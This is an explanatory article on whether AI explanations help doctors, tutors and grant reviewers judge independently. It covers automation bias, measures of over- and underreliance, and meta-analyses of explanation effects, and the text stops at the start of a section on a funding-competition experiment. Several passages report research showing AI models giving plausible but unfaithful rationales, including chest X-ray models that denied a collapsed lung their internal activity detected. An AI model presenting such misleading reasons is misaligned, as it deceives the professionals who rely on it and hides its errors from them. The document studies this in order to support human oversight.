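# How AI explanations can help professionals judge for themselves instead of deferring

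## What does it mean to keep independent judgment when an AI gives advice?

Doctors, tutors, grant reviewers and other professionals increasingly make decisions with an AI recommendation in front of them. A recommendation is the answer or action the AI proposes for a case, such as a diagnosis, a forecast that a pupil will fall behind, or a score for a funding proposal. It often comes with an explanation, which is anything displayed with the recommendation, or in its place, to show why it might be right. The field of explainable AI develops these explanations, and some of its research studies how they affect the people who read them. An explanation may help a professional notice an AI's mistake, but it may also make the mistake more convincing.

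It can be hard to tell which is happening. For example, Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked four small open AI models whether a chest X-ray showed a pneumothorax, a condition in which air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. The X-ray did show one, and two models answered yes and described the thin line at the edge of the collapsed lung. The other two answered no. One of these added that the lungs were well expanded, that there was no visible air outside them, and that the mediastinum, the tissue between the lungs, was central. A radiologist might write much the same about a healthy chest.

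Suppose a doctor in an emergency department has this film on her screen with that last answer beside it. An untreated pneumothorax can kill within hours. She has to decide what to do, and she cannot tell from the wording that the answer is wrong.

We might say that she judges independently if she reasons from the evidence of the case. She looks for the edge of the lung, asks when the chest pain began, and draws the conclusion that these support. Rejecting the wrong advice is not enough, because a doctor who distrusts all software would reject it too, along with the two correct answers. A doctor who reasons from the evidence may end up agreeing with the AI. She may even look carefully, miss that edge and accept the wrong answer, so reasoning from the evidence does not guarantee the right result on any one film.

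She may also have to decide without AI, on a night when the software is down or in a hospital that never bought it. Her unaided accuracy, meaning how often she decides correctly without AI, depends more on years of practice than on any single decision. Software that circles every suspicious region might help her today but deprive her of the searching practice that keeps her good at finding them herself.

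Independent judgment in the full sense means reaching a conclusion from the evidence of the case, and being able to reject the AI's advice and to decide well without it. A professional can meet some of these conditions but not others, and an explanation that helps with one may not help with the rest.

### Why not simply defer?

A doctor should sometimes defer to an AI, because it may be more accurate than she is. Suppose the AI reads 95 of 100 X-rays correctly and the doctor, working alone, reads 85 correctly. If she cannot tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, her best policy is to accept them all and make five errors instead of fifteen. Overruling yes-or-no answers reduces errors only if more than half of the overruled answers were wrong. If she overrules ten answers and four of them were wrong, she corrects four errors and introduces six.

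That threshold changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. If missing a collapsed lung is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to override the AI's "no" whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds one in ten.

Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes the "Validation View" held by some writers on medical AI. On this view, a medical tool needs proof that it is accurate and reliable, and the better the proof, the less anyone needs explanations. Nobody expects an explanation when a calculator multiplies two large numbers. Hildt also notes that if AI proves more accurate than established practice, doctors may become obliged to rely on it.

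This argument is reasonable, but it depends on knowing the AI's accuracy on cases like the one at hand, and the available figure is usually an average. In Kale and Bajwa's audit, the model with the best overall accuracy, MedGemma, answered 70% of the questions correctly, but it detected 74% of enlarged hearts and only 38% of collapsed lungs. The two models that failed to detect the collapsed lung in the example detected none in the 432 films that showed one. These models are small and better ones exist, but an average can hide a weak spot in a strong system too, and a doctor who defers because of the average will also defer on the cases the system handles badly.

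The AI also lacks information that the doctor has. A model given only an X-ray and a question has no record that the patient fell off a ladder an hour ago. Hildt points out that a tool for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in adults receives no information about posture, facial expression or lifestyle, all of which a clinician picks up in conversation. The choice of treatment also depends on the patient's values. A treatment that may swell the fingers is a more serious concern for a pianist than for a teacher, and the AI's accuracy doesn't determine which of them should take it.

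Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, observes that AI often matches or surpasses human experts in accuracy, but people remain responsible for the outcome. A doctor who must answer for a decision needs some basis for it beyond the software's recommendation.

The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar view in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Some software for clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device, but only if it enables them to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations and so rely primarily on their own judgment. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. Software that analyses medical images is also excluded, so the X-ray models could not use this exemption.

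The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out a related rule in the European Union's AI Act. The people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically, and override it. The Act's high-risk obligations do not apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives their start as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

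Professionals who judge for themselves also maintain their skills, which matters even if a particular piece of advice is perfect. People who hand a task to an AI stop practising it, yet their employers still expect them to step in when the AI fails. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) accept that some deskilling is harmless. Slower mental arithmetic matters little, for example, because calculators are highly reliable and the skill is self-contained. They argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most written rationales, are different because they are not yet reliable across everything people use them for. The skills at risk also include critical reasoning, which people need to judge the AI's output.

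### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Researchers describe what a person does with advice in terms of reliance. For a single recommendation there are four possibilities.

| | The recommendation is right | The recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| The person rejects it | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, case by case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. By that standard, the doctor who accepts all 100 answers from the 95%-accurate AI is merely complying with it, not relying on it appropriately, even though accepting them all is her best available policy. To do better than the AI, she would need a way to pick out the five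 wrong answers, which an explanation would ideally give her.

These terms describe behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues separate reliance from trust, which is an attitude. A doctor may distrust the software and still accept its answer because the waiting room is full. The terms also don't describe how a doctor reached her decision. A doctor who studied the film, missed the line and agreed with the AI has overrelied, and so has a doctor who never looked. Experimenters can measure how often people accept wrong answers, but that rate doesn't distinguish between the two doctors.

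Underreliance gets less attention, though it can do as much harm. Hildt describes emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen whose software analysed calls and alerted them to likely cardiac arrests. The software missed fewer arrests than the dispatchers did, but its alerts made no significant difference to how many they recognised. The alerts came without reasons and a fairly high number were false, so the dispatchers' reluctance may have been sensible, but nobody has studied why they held back.

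Automation bias, one cause of overreliance, is the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgment. The term comes from aviation research of the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues applied it to the errors pilots make when they rely on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka divides these errors into errors of commission, in which people follow an automated directive without checking it or despite contrary information from other sources, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the automation did not flag it.

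The same flaw in the X-ray software could lead to an error of commission or omission, depending on the design of the screen. If the screen shows "no pneumothorax" and the doctor sends the patient home despite a visible line on the film, she makes an error of commission. If the software flags only suspicious films and she never opens this one because it wasn't flagged, she makes an error of omission. She then has no explanation to read, so a better one could not have helped.

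### Kinds of explanation

Where there is an explanation, it usually takes one of the following forms. The examples are invented, apart from the last.

- Feature attribution lists the inputs that pushed the output one way or the other, often with a weight for each. A tool that forecasts whether a pupil will fail a course might show that missed homework raised the risk by 20 points and good quiz marks lowered it by 5.
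- An image heat map colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. On a chest film, a red patch might cover the top of the left lung.
- Similar cases come from the data on which developers built the model. The doctor might see three earlier films that resemble the present one, each with its confirmed diagnosis.
- A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would change the output. A grant reviewer might read that the proposal would have moved from "reject" to "fund" with a second study site.
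- A written rationale gives reasons in sentences, as the four models did for the collapsed lung.

Developers can also use several of these forms to build a contrastive explanation, which explains why the AI recommends one option over a particular alternative.

Every form of explanation leaves something for the reader to interpret. A red patch shows which area influenced the model's output, but not why. Hildt describes how clinicians fill this gap with their own medical knowledge and may easily assume that the model relied on the same features they would. If they do, the patch will reassure them more than it should.

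### Plausible and faithful explanations

Written rationales encourage the same assumption more strongly, because they read like a colleague's reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish between the qualities one might want in an explanation. The two that matter most here are plausibility and faithfulness, which Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) define in *From Plausible to Actionable*. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people or matches human reasoning. It is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and neither ensures that the recommendation is correct.

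Imagine a model that has learned to detect chest drains instead of collapsed lungs, because most of the collapsed lungs in its training X-rays had already been treated with a drain. Given an X-ray of an untreated collapsed lung, it outputs "no collapsed lung". A faithful explanation would be that no drain is visible, and any doctor would see at once that this is no reason to rule out a collapsed lung. A plausible explanation would be that the lungs are well expanded and the mediastinum is central. The faithful explanation is less convincing but far more useful to the doctor, because it exposes the error.

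Tests of real models support this worry. Kale and Bajwa found that a simple classifier could detect a pneumothorax from the internal activity of the two failing models, even though their output denied it. This casts doubt on whether the models answered "no" because no air was visible. Even a correct "yes" with a good description of the lung's edge may not be based on the X-ray. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, identified a medical model that answered yes to every question, whatever the film showed. Another model, given only the text of the questions, was right 92% of the time on a set where the finding was always present.

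Other kinds of explanation have this problem. *State over Tokens* (2025) gathers evidence that the reasoning a language model writes before answering can omit factors that affected the answer. Some heat maps come from LIME, which approximates a complex model with a simpler one around a single case. Hildt warns that the approximation may misrepresent the original model. In one project on Alzheimer's disease, researchers trained several models on the same task, and LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each. It is unclear whether the models or LIME caused the differences.

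Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people treat written rationales as arguments to evaluate, not as accounts of what went on inside the model. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, meaning one that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. These claims seem hard to reconcile, but how much faithfulness matters to a doctor depends on what she can check. She can check the claim that the mediastinum is central by looking at the film, regardless of how the model produced it. But if the rationale refers only to an overall pattern typical of healthy lungs, she has nothing definite to look for. She can then use it only as a sign of how well the model handled the case, and an unfaithful rationale is a poor sign of that.

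*CXReasonAgent* (2026) argues that a tool for reading chest X-rays should show its evidence on the image, because text alone makes it difficult to verify how a conclusion follows from the image. This would make the doctor's check quicker, but she would still have to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. For example, a central mediastinum doesn't rule out a partly collapsed lung.

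## How do experiments measure over-reliance and independent reasoning?

Researchers choose cases whose correct answers they already know, make sure the AI is wrong on some of them, and give the cases to many people. They usually assign people at random to see explanations or not, and compare how each group responds to right and wrong advice. They need many people and cases because one doctor's response to one X-ray cannot show whether an explanation helped her. If she accepts a wrong answer, the explanation may have persuaded her, or she may have misread the X-ray before reading the explanation.

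### Answering before and after the advice

In the most common design, a participant sees each case without AI support and records an answer. The participant then sees the AI's recommendation, with or without an explanation, and either keeps the first answer or changes it. Psychologists developed this procedure to study how people take advice from each other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found this design, sometimes with extra steps, in 20 of the 22 experimental papers it reviewed.

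In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked about 200 people from an online panel to spot fake hotel reviews. Each participant judged whether each of 16 reviews was genuine or fake and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. Half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI most. The AI, a simple text classifier, was generally right on about 86% of reviews, but the researchers chose the 16 so that it misjudged eight. Otherwise it would have made only about two errors, too few to show much about how people handle wrong advice.

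The first answer shows whether someone who ends up agreeing with wrong advice gave up a correct judgment or had already made the same mistake.

Some experiments instead show the AI's advice immediately. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues gave 47 people 50 short biographies and asked them to pick each person's occupation from a list of five. The AI's prediction appeared above each biography, and one in every five predictions was wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of wrong predictions that a participant agreed with. Many experiments use this rate, which is simple and doesn't require participants to answer before seeing the advice. But it doesn't distinguish people who would have picked the wrong occupation anyway from people who picked it because of the prediction.

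A comparison group that works without AI solves part of this problem. If unaided people get 50% of those cases wrong and people with the AI get 80% wrong, the wrong advice raised the error rate by 30 percentage points. Researchers still can't tell which participants it misled, or on which cases.

Showing the advice at once has the advantage of matching how many professionals work. A doctor whose software has already marked the film, for example, doesn't record her own opinion first. Having to answer before seeing the advice makes people look at the case, so an experiment that requires this may find less over-reliance than the same software would cause in her hospital. As researchers normally run them, neither design captures errors of omission, because participants have to answer every case and so can't overlook a film that the AI failed to flag.

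### An example with 100 films

Suppose a doctor judges whether the lung has collapsed in each of 100 chest films. For each film, she answers, sees the AI's answer, and answers again. Her first answer is right on 70 films and the AI's is right on 80. They disagree on 30 films, and she switches to the AI's answer on 21 of these. When they agree, she keeps her answer.

| First answer and advice | Films | What the doctor does | Right at the end |
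|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | Switches on 15 | 15 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | Switches on 6 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

She ends with 79 right answers, nine more than she had at first. She would have scored 80 if she had accepted all of the AI's answers. She overruled the AI nine times, and it was wrong on four of those films and right on five, so overruling it lowered her score by one.

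The AI was wrong on 20 films, and she finished with its wrong answer on 16 of them, so her overreliance rate is 80%. That rate overstates the harm done by the advice, because she had already made the same mistake by herself on ten of the 16 films and gave up a right answer on only six.

Schemmer and colleagues exclude the 70 films on which the doctor and the AI agree, because her final answer on those can't show whether the advice affected it. They calculate two ratios from the remaining films.

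- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the first answer is wrong and the advice is right. It is the share of these in which the person switches to the advice. The doctor switched on 15 of 20, so hers is 0.75.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the first answer is right and the advice is wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps the first answer. The doctor kept hers on 4 of 10, so hers is 0.40.

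Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both ratios. Neither ratio means much alone, because a doctor who always switches has a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0, and a doctor who never switches has the reverse. A doctor who switched at random would do so equally often for right and wrong advice, and her two ratios would add up to about 1. In the example they add up to 1.15. The doctor switched on 75% of the films where switching helped and 60% of the films where it did harm, so she was only a little better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

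The same check changes how one reads the hotel-review experiment. Among participants who saw no highlighting, relative self-reliance was 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance in that group was only 30%, so participants switched to the AI's answer on 30% of the reviews where switching would help and 28% of those where it would hurt. With highlighting, the figures were 39% and 31%. People who mostly kept their first answers and had little idea when the AI was right would produce figures much like those of the group without highlighting. Participants' first answers were right only about 55% of the time, in a task where guessing gives 50%, so they had little basis for judging the AI's advice.

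An explanation can also raise one ratio while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. Someone who looked only at relative AI reliance might have concluded that the examples helped.

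Combining results for right and wrong advice into one figure can also hide this. Some researchers report the share of all cases in which people accept right advice or reject wrong advice, but a person who accepts everything from an 80%-accurate AI scores 80% on that measure. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised this combined figure by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

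Agreement rates are even harder to interpret. The doctor in the example ends up agreeing with the AI on 91 films, but she had already reached the same answer on 70 before she saw the AI's.

### Numerical estimates and written advice

Many professional judgments are numbers, such as a forecast mark or a score for a grant proposal. For these, researchers often use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the AI's:

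weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Say a tutor expects a pupil to get 60 in an exam. The AI forecasts 80, and the tutor revises the estimate to 70. The tutor moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI's forecast, so the weight of advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the tutor ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means the tutor adopted its forecast. If the AI also forecasts 60, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

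The weight of advice measures how much the advice influenced the tutor's estimate, whether or not it improved it. The revised estimate of 70 is exactly right if the pupil gets 70, but if the pupil gets 58, the revision increased the error from 2 marks to 12. Researchers therefore also need to compare the tutor's error before and after the advice, separately for good and bad forecasts.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that these measures work poorly for conversations with a language model. A grant reviewer might ask a chatbot for the case for and against a proposal and receive no recommendation. She might then accept its criticism of the budget, reject its criticism of the method, and paste two of its sentences into her report. It is unclear whether this counts as relying on the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing drafts written before and after the exchange, sentence by sentence,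 and tracking whether an early suggestion shapes what the user decides several turns later. Where there is no agreed right answer, they would judge reliance by its outcome, which may take weeks to appear.

### Following too often, or on the wrong cases

A doctor may accept an AI's wrong answers because she follows it too readily, or because she follows it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the losses from these two causes using statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty.

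They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer. She can choose only between those two answers, but she knows exactly how likely each is to be right, given everything in the case. If the 100 films contain enough information to settle every disagreement, the calculation runs as follows.

1. The baseline is the best score available from always following the same source. The doctor's first answers score 70 and the AI scores 80, so the baseline is 80.
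2. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. She picks the right answer on all 30 disagreements and fails only on the ten films where both answers are wrong, so the benchmark is 90.
3. The reliance level is the share of disagreements on which a person ends with the AI's answer. The doctor's is 21 out of 30, or 70%. The ideal decision-maker's is 20 out of 30, or 67%.
4. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI as often as the doctor did would follow it on the 20 films where it was right and on one where it was wrong. She would score 89.
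5. The doctor scored 79.

The doctor is therefore 11 films short of the benchmark. She lost one film by following the AI too often (90 − 89) and ten by following it on the wrong films (89 − 79). Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. They divide each by the gap between baseline and benchmark, here 10 films, which gives a reliance loss of 0.1 and a discrimination loss of 1.0. The total exceeds 1 because the doctor did worse than the baseline.

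Guo and colleagues also define over-reliance differently from most researchers. They count a person as over-relying if she follows the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. By that definition the doctor over-relies only slightly, although she accepted 80% of the wrong answers.

The difference affects what would help her. Telling her to trust the AI less would do little good, because she would reject more of its right answers along with the wrong ones. She needs a way to recognise the films it gets wrong. Someone with a large reliance loss, however, might benefit just from learning how accurate the AI is.

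These figures depend heavily on the assumption about the films. If nothing in the films could settle a disagreement, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI every time and score 80, because the AI is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. The benchmark would then equal the baseline, and the doctor's mistake would be following the AI too rarely. Someone who followed the AI on 21 disagreements chosen at random would average 77 right answers. The doctor scored 79, so she may have seen something useful in the films, though a difference of two could be luck.

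Researchers rarely know how much an ideal decision-maker could have learned from a case, so Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower estimate of the benchmark. The upper estimate assumes the ideal decision-maker could work out the correct answer from each case, as in the worked example. For the lower estimate, they group similar cases and assume the ideal decision-maker learns only whether the person or the AI does better in each group.

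Under the framework, an explanation makes no difference to the ideal decision-maker. Guo and colleagues reason that an explanation only reworks information already in the case and the AI's answer, all of which she has used. Real people miss things, so explanations can help them. A heat map might draw a doctor's eye to the edge of the lung, and a written rationale might contain a medical fact she never learned.

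Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. One was by Bansal and colleagues, who had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. They suspected that explanations had failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. The re-analysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance only a little, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

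Another experiment, by Lai and Tan, also used fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker with both sets of answers gained little over using the AI's alone. Human-AI synergy was therefore hardly possible, however good the explanations were.

The remaining experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, compared two designs in which participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, and others saw it at once. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment, they found that people who answered first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at telling when it was right. This supports the worry that asking for a first answer changes the behaviour researchers want to measure.

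The framework assumes that people choose one of two answers, so it doesn't cover the tutor who settles on 70, halfway between 60 and 80.

### Could participants have found the right answer?

The overreliance rate and Schemmer's two ratios all compare people's answers with the truth, which participants may have had no way to discover. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call a decision biased or flawed only if the participant had enough information to work out the best choice. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. Similarly, it can be sensible to accept a recommendation that turns out to be wrong.

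They illustrate the problem with an invented study in which people decide whether to book each of 20 flights. Participants see details of the flight, the AI's prediction of whether it will be late, and a figure for the AI's "confidence". They start with $10 and lose 50 cents whenever they book a late flight or turn down a punctual one. They know the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are late. The group that also sees explanations follows wrong predictions more often. The fictional researchers conclude that explanations promote overreliance.

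But the participants didn't know how common delays were, so they couldn't work out whether to follow a prediction. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, a prediction of "late" is right 80% of the time. If only 10 in 100 are late, the AI correctly flags 8 of those and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 punctual ones, so "late" is right only 31% of the time. They couldn't rely on the confidence figure to decide either, because the researchers never explain exactly what probability it represents.

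Hullman and colleagues then examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their standard applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants in at least one condition enough information to identify the best choice, and only seven did so in every condition. Some researchers told participants the AI's overall accuracy, then showed them a selection of cases on which its accuracy was different.

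The hotel-review experiment is open to a similar objection. Participants didn't know that the AI would be wrong about half of the reviews, and two practice reviews could hardly have taught them this. A participant who followed the AI because they assumed it was usually right would have scored poorly on relative self-reliance.

Randomised comparisons are still valid despite the objection, as Hullman and colleagues accept. If people who saw explanations accepted more wrong advice than people who didn't, then the explanations changed what they did. A hospital has reason to care about that even if nobody could have known the advice was wrong, but it can't conclude from this result that its doctors reasoned badly.

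Researchers can meet the objection by telling participants how common each outcome is, or by showing them a sample of earlier cases with both the AI's answers and the true ones. They can also state how they will score each decision and pay people by the same rule. Hullman and colleagues found that only seven of the 39 studies did this throughout. They also recommend simulating an ideal participant before the experiment starts, to check that the advice makes enough difference to the score. Afterwards, researchers should compare real participants' scores with the best attainable one, which may be well below 100%.

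Asking for probabilities also helps, because a doctor who is 55% sure that a lung has collapsed and one who is 99% sure will both answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question. Researchers can score the probabilities with a rule that rewards honest estimates, for example by penalising the square of the error.

Experienced professionals are especially hard to assess because they bring knowledge that no researcher could list. Hullman and colleagues suggest treating the professional's initial answer as part of the available information and asking whether the person chose well between that answer and the AI's. Guo and colleagues take this approach. Another option is to use only cases that can be settled from the material alone, such as films on which independent radiologists can see the edge of the collapsed lung without AI.

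### Evidence of reasoning and skill

Researchers need other evidence to tell whether a doctor kept a correct answer because she studied the film or because she distrusts all software.

Time is the easiest measure to collect. In the experiment with 50 biographies, people spent less time on each one as they went on, and they agreed with more of the AI's wrong predictions. They may have stopped checking, or they may have become quicker at the task and come to trust the AI for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues split the work into short sessions to reduce fatigue, but this did not settle the question. People in the short sessions took longer over each biography, perhaps only because they were reading on their phones.

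Recording what people look at is more informative. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest logging whether users click through to an AI's sources or ask it follow-up questions. It also matters whether users consult the evidence or just the explanation, since a doctor can read an AI's rationale without looking at the X-ray. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI made more use of its explanations, while people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less.

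Researchers can also ask for written reasons before and after the advice appears. If a doctor mentions something on the film that the AI's rationale left out, she has probably looked for herself. If she repeats the rationale, researchers can't tell whether she did. People can invent reasons for a decision they have already made, so written reasons are stronger evidence when combined with a record of what the person examined.

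A more informative test separates errors in the explanation from errors in the recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes work by Morrison and colleagues that allows for correct recommendations with wrong explanations, and the reverse. For example, an AI might correctly report a collapsed lung but explain that it is on the left when it is on the right. A doctor who accepts the diagnosis but corrects the side has clearly examined the X-ray.

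Many researchers ask people whether they trust the AI, which is much easier than measuring their behaviour, but the answers predict that behaviour poorly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, how much people said they relied on the AI accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, even though people with highlighting switched to correct advice more often. Even a questionnaire that perfectly predicted how often people follow advice would not measure whether they can tell when the AI is wrong.

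None of this evidence shows how well a person would decide with no AI at all. Advice on earlier cases can influence even the first answers people give before seeing the advice on a new case. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 lay people to use lists of symptoms to tell colds, flu and dengue fever apart. Participants worked with two AIs, one of which diagnosed dengue too often because its training data had far too many dengue cases. Over 60 cases with that AI, participants became more likely to answer "dengue" even before seeing its advice. Von Felten and colleagues added this analysis after registering their plans, so the finding needs to be replicated, but it is a good reason not to treat first answers late in an experiment as a measure of unaided accuracy.

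A better test measures people's unaided accuracy before and after they work with the AI for a while, using new cases of similar difficulty the second time. A randomly chosen comparison group practises without AI, because people tend to improve with practice anyway. Suppose that unaided accuracy rises from 70% to 74% among people who used the AI, and from 70% to 78% in the comparison group. The AI users have learned something, but less than they would have learned by practising without it. Repeating the test weeks later shows whether the difference lasts. Few researchers do this, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that studies of reliance rarely measure loss of skill.

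## Do ordinary explanations help people reject wrong advice, and when do people check them?

On average, adding an explanation to an AI's recommendation makes little difference to how often people decide correctly, but results vary widely between experiments. In one set of maze puzzles, an explanation that marked the AI's mistakes in a different colour led participants to reject every wrong recommendation. In a funding competition, written rationales roughly halved how often people overruled bad advice. Whether explanations help seems to depend largely on how easily people can check them.

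### The average effect of adding explanations

Haag's meta-analysis combined 33 experiments from 27 papers. The explanations were feature attributions, similar cases or counterfactuals, and each decision was either right or wrong. People who had recommendations with explanations did much better than people who had no support (about 4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who had the recommendations alone (7,706 participants).

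Haag reports both results as standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. For people given both recommendations and explanations, the difference was 0.52 compared with no support and 0.09 compared with recommendations alone. If doctors' scores on 100 chest films had a standard deviation of 10, doctors given both would average about five more correct films than doctors working alone, but only about one more than doctors given recommendations alone.

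Even that one film may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment for its risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in how researchers ran or reported it distorted the result. For example, some researchers didn't say how they had assigned people to groups, and some excluded participants afterwards. Explanations added 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where the effect was too little to distinguish from zero. This doubt doesn't extend to AI support itself, whose advantage over no support was 0.37 in the experiments that raised some concerns and 0.62 in the low-risk ones.

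No kind of explanation was clearly better than the others. Feature attributions added 0.11, similar cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. Haag suggests that an explanation has to suit the task. A counterfactual might help someone exploring how a model behaves but distract someone who has to classify cases quickly.

Haag's results combine right and wrong advice, so they can't show whether explanations reduced overreliance. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 films. Without explanations, a doctor accepts 64 of its 80 right answers and rejects 12 of its 20 wrong ones, so she gets 76 films right. With explanations, she accepts 68 of the right answers and rejects 9 of the wrong ones, so she gets 77 right. But she now accepts 11 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 8, which raises her overreliance rate from 40% to 55%. An average gain as small as Haag's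 could therefore occur even if explanations made overreliance worse.

### Outcome feedback

Haag asked whether explanations improve on the same AI without them. A harder test is whether explanations help people achieve human-AI synergy, where a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone examined synergy in a meta-analysis of 74 studies. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to achieve synergy when people were more accurate than the AI, but not when the AI was more accurate. Neither explanations nor displaying the AI's confidence produced synergy.

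Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the same 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, and argue that participants had little chance to learn to tell when the AI was likely to be wrong. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without being told the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave this outcome feedback in any condition.

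The results differed depending on whether people received this feedback. Berger and colleagues measured synergy with Hedges' g, a standardised mean difference. A positive value indicates synergy.

| | Hedges' g | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.3 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |

Among studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. For example, a doctor who learns the true diagnosis after each X-ray might notice that the AI tends to miss small lung collapses, and that it describes the lungs as well expanded when it misses one. She would then know to search the edge of the lung when she reads that phrase, whereas without feedback she would have little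 reason to doubt it.

The evidence for this is thin. The figure for explanations with feedback comes from 24 effect sizes in at most ten studies, and its interval includes zero. The comparison is also correlational, because no study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. Berger and colleagues controlled for each study characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. That makes the result more credible, but it can't rule out unrecorded differences between the studies.

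The −0.31 also doesn't mean that explanations made people's decisions worse. If an AI alone gets 95% of cases right and people using it with explanations get 88%, synergy is negative, even if the same people would have got only 86% without the explanations.

Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in an experiment, and Berger and colleagues point out that people learn poorly when feedback is late or unreliable. A doctor who sends a patient home may never hear that the patient had a collapsed lung. A grant reviewer seldom finds out what a rejected project would have achieved, so she learns about the AI's mistakes mostly when it recommends funding. Practising on old cases with known outcomes would avoid part of this problem, provided the old cases resemble the new ones.

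### Written rationales in a funding competition

The explanations in Haag's meta-analysis did not include the written rationales that language models produce. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested these rationales, run with MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that supports social entrepreneurs. In it, 228 people screened 48 real applications to a global health competition, making 3,002 decisions.

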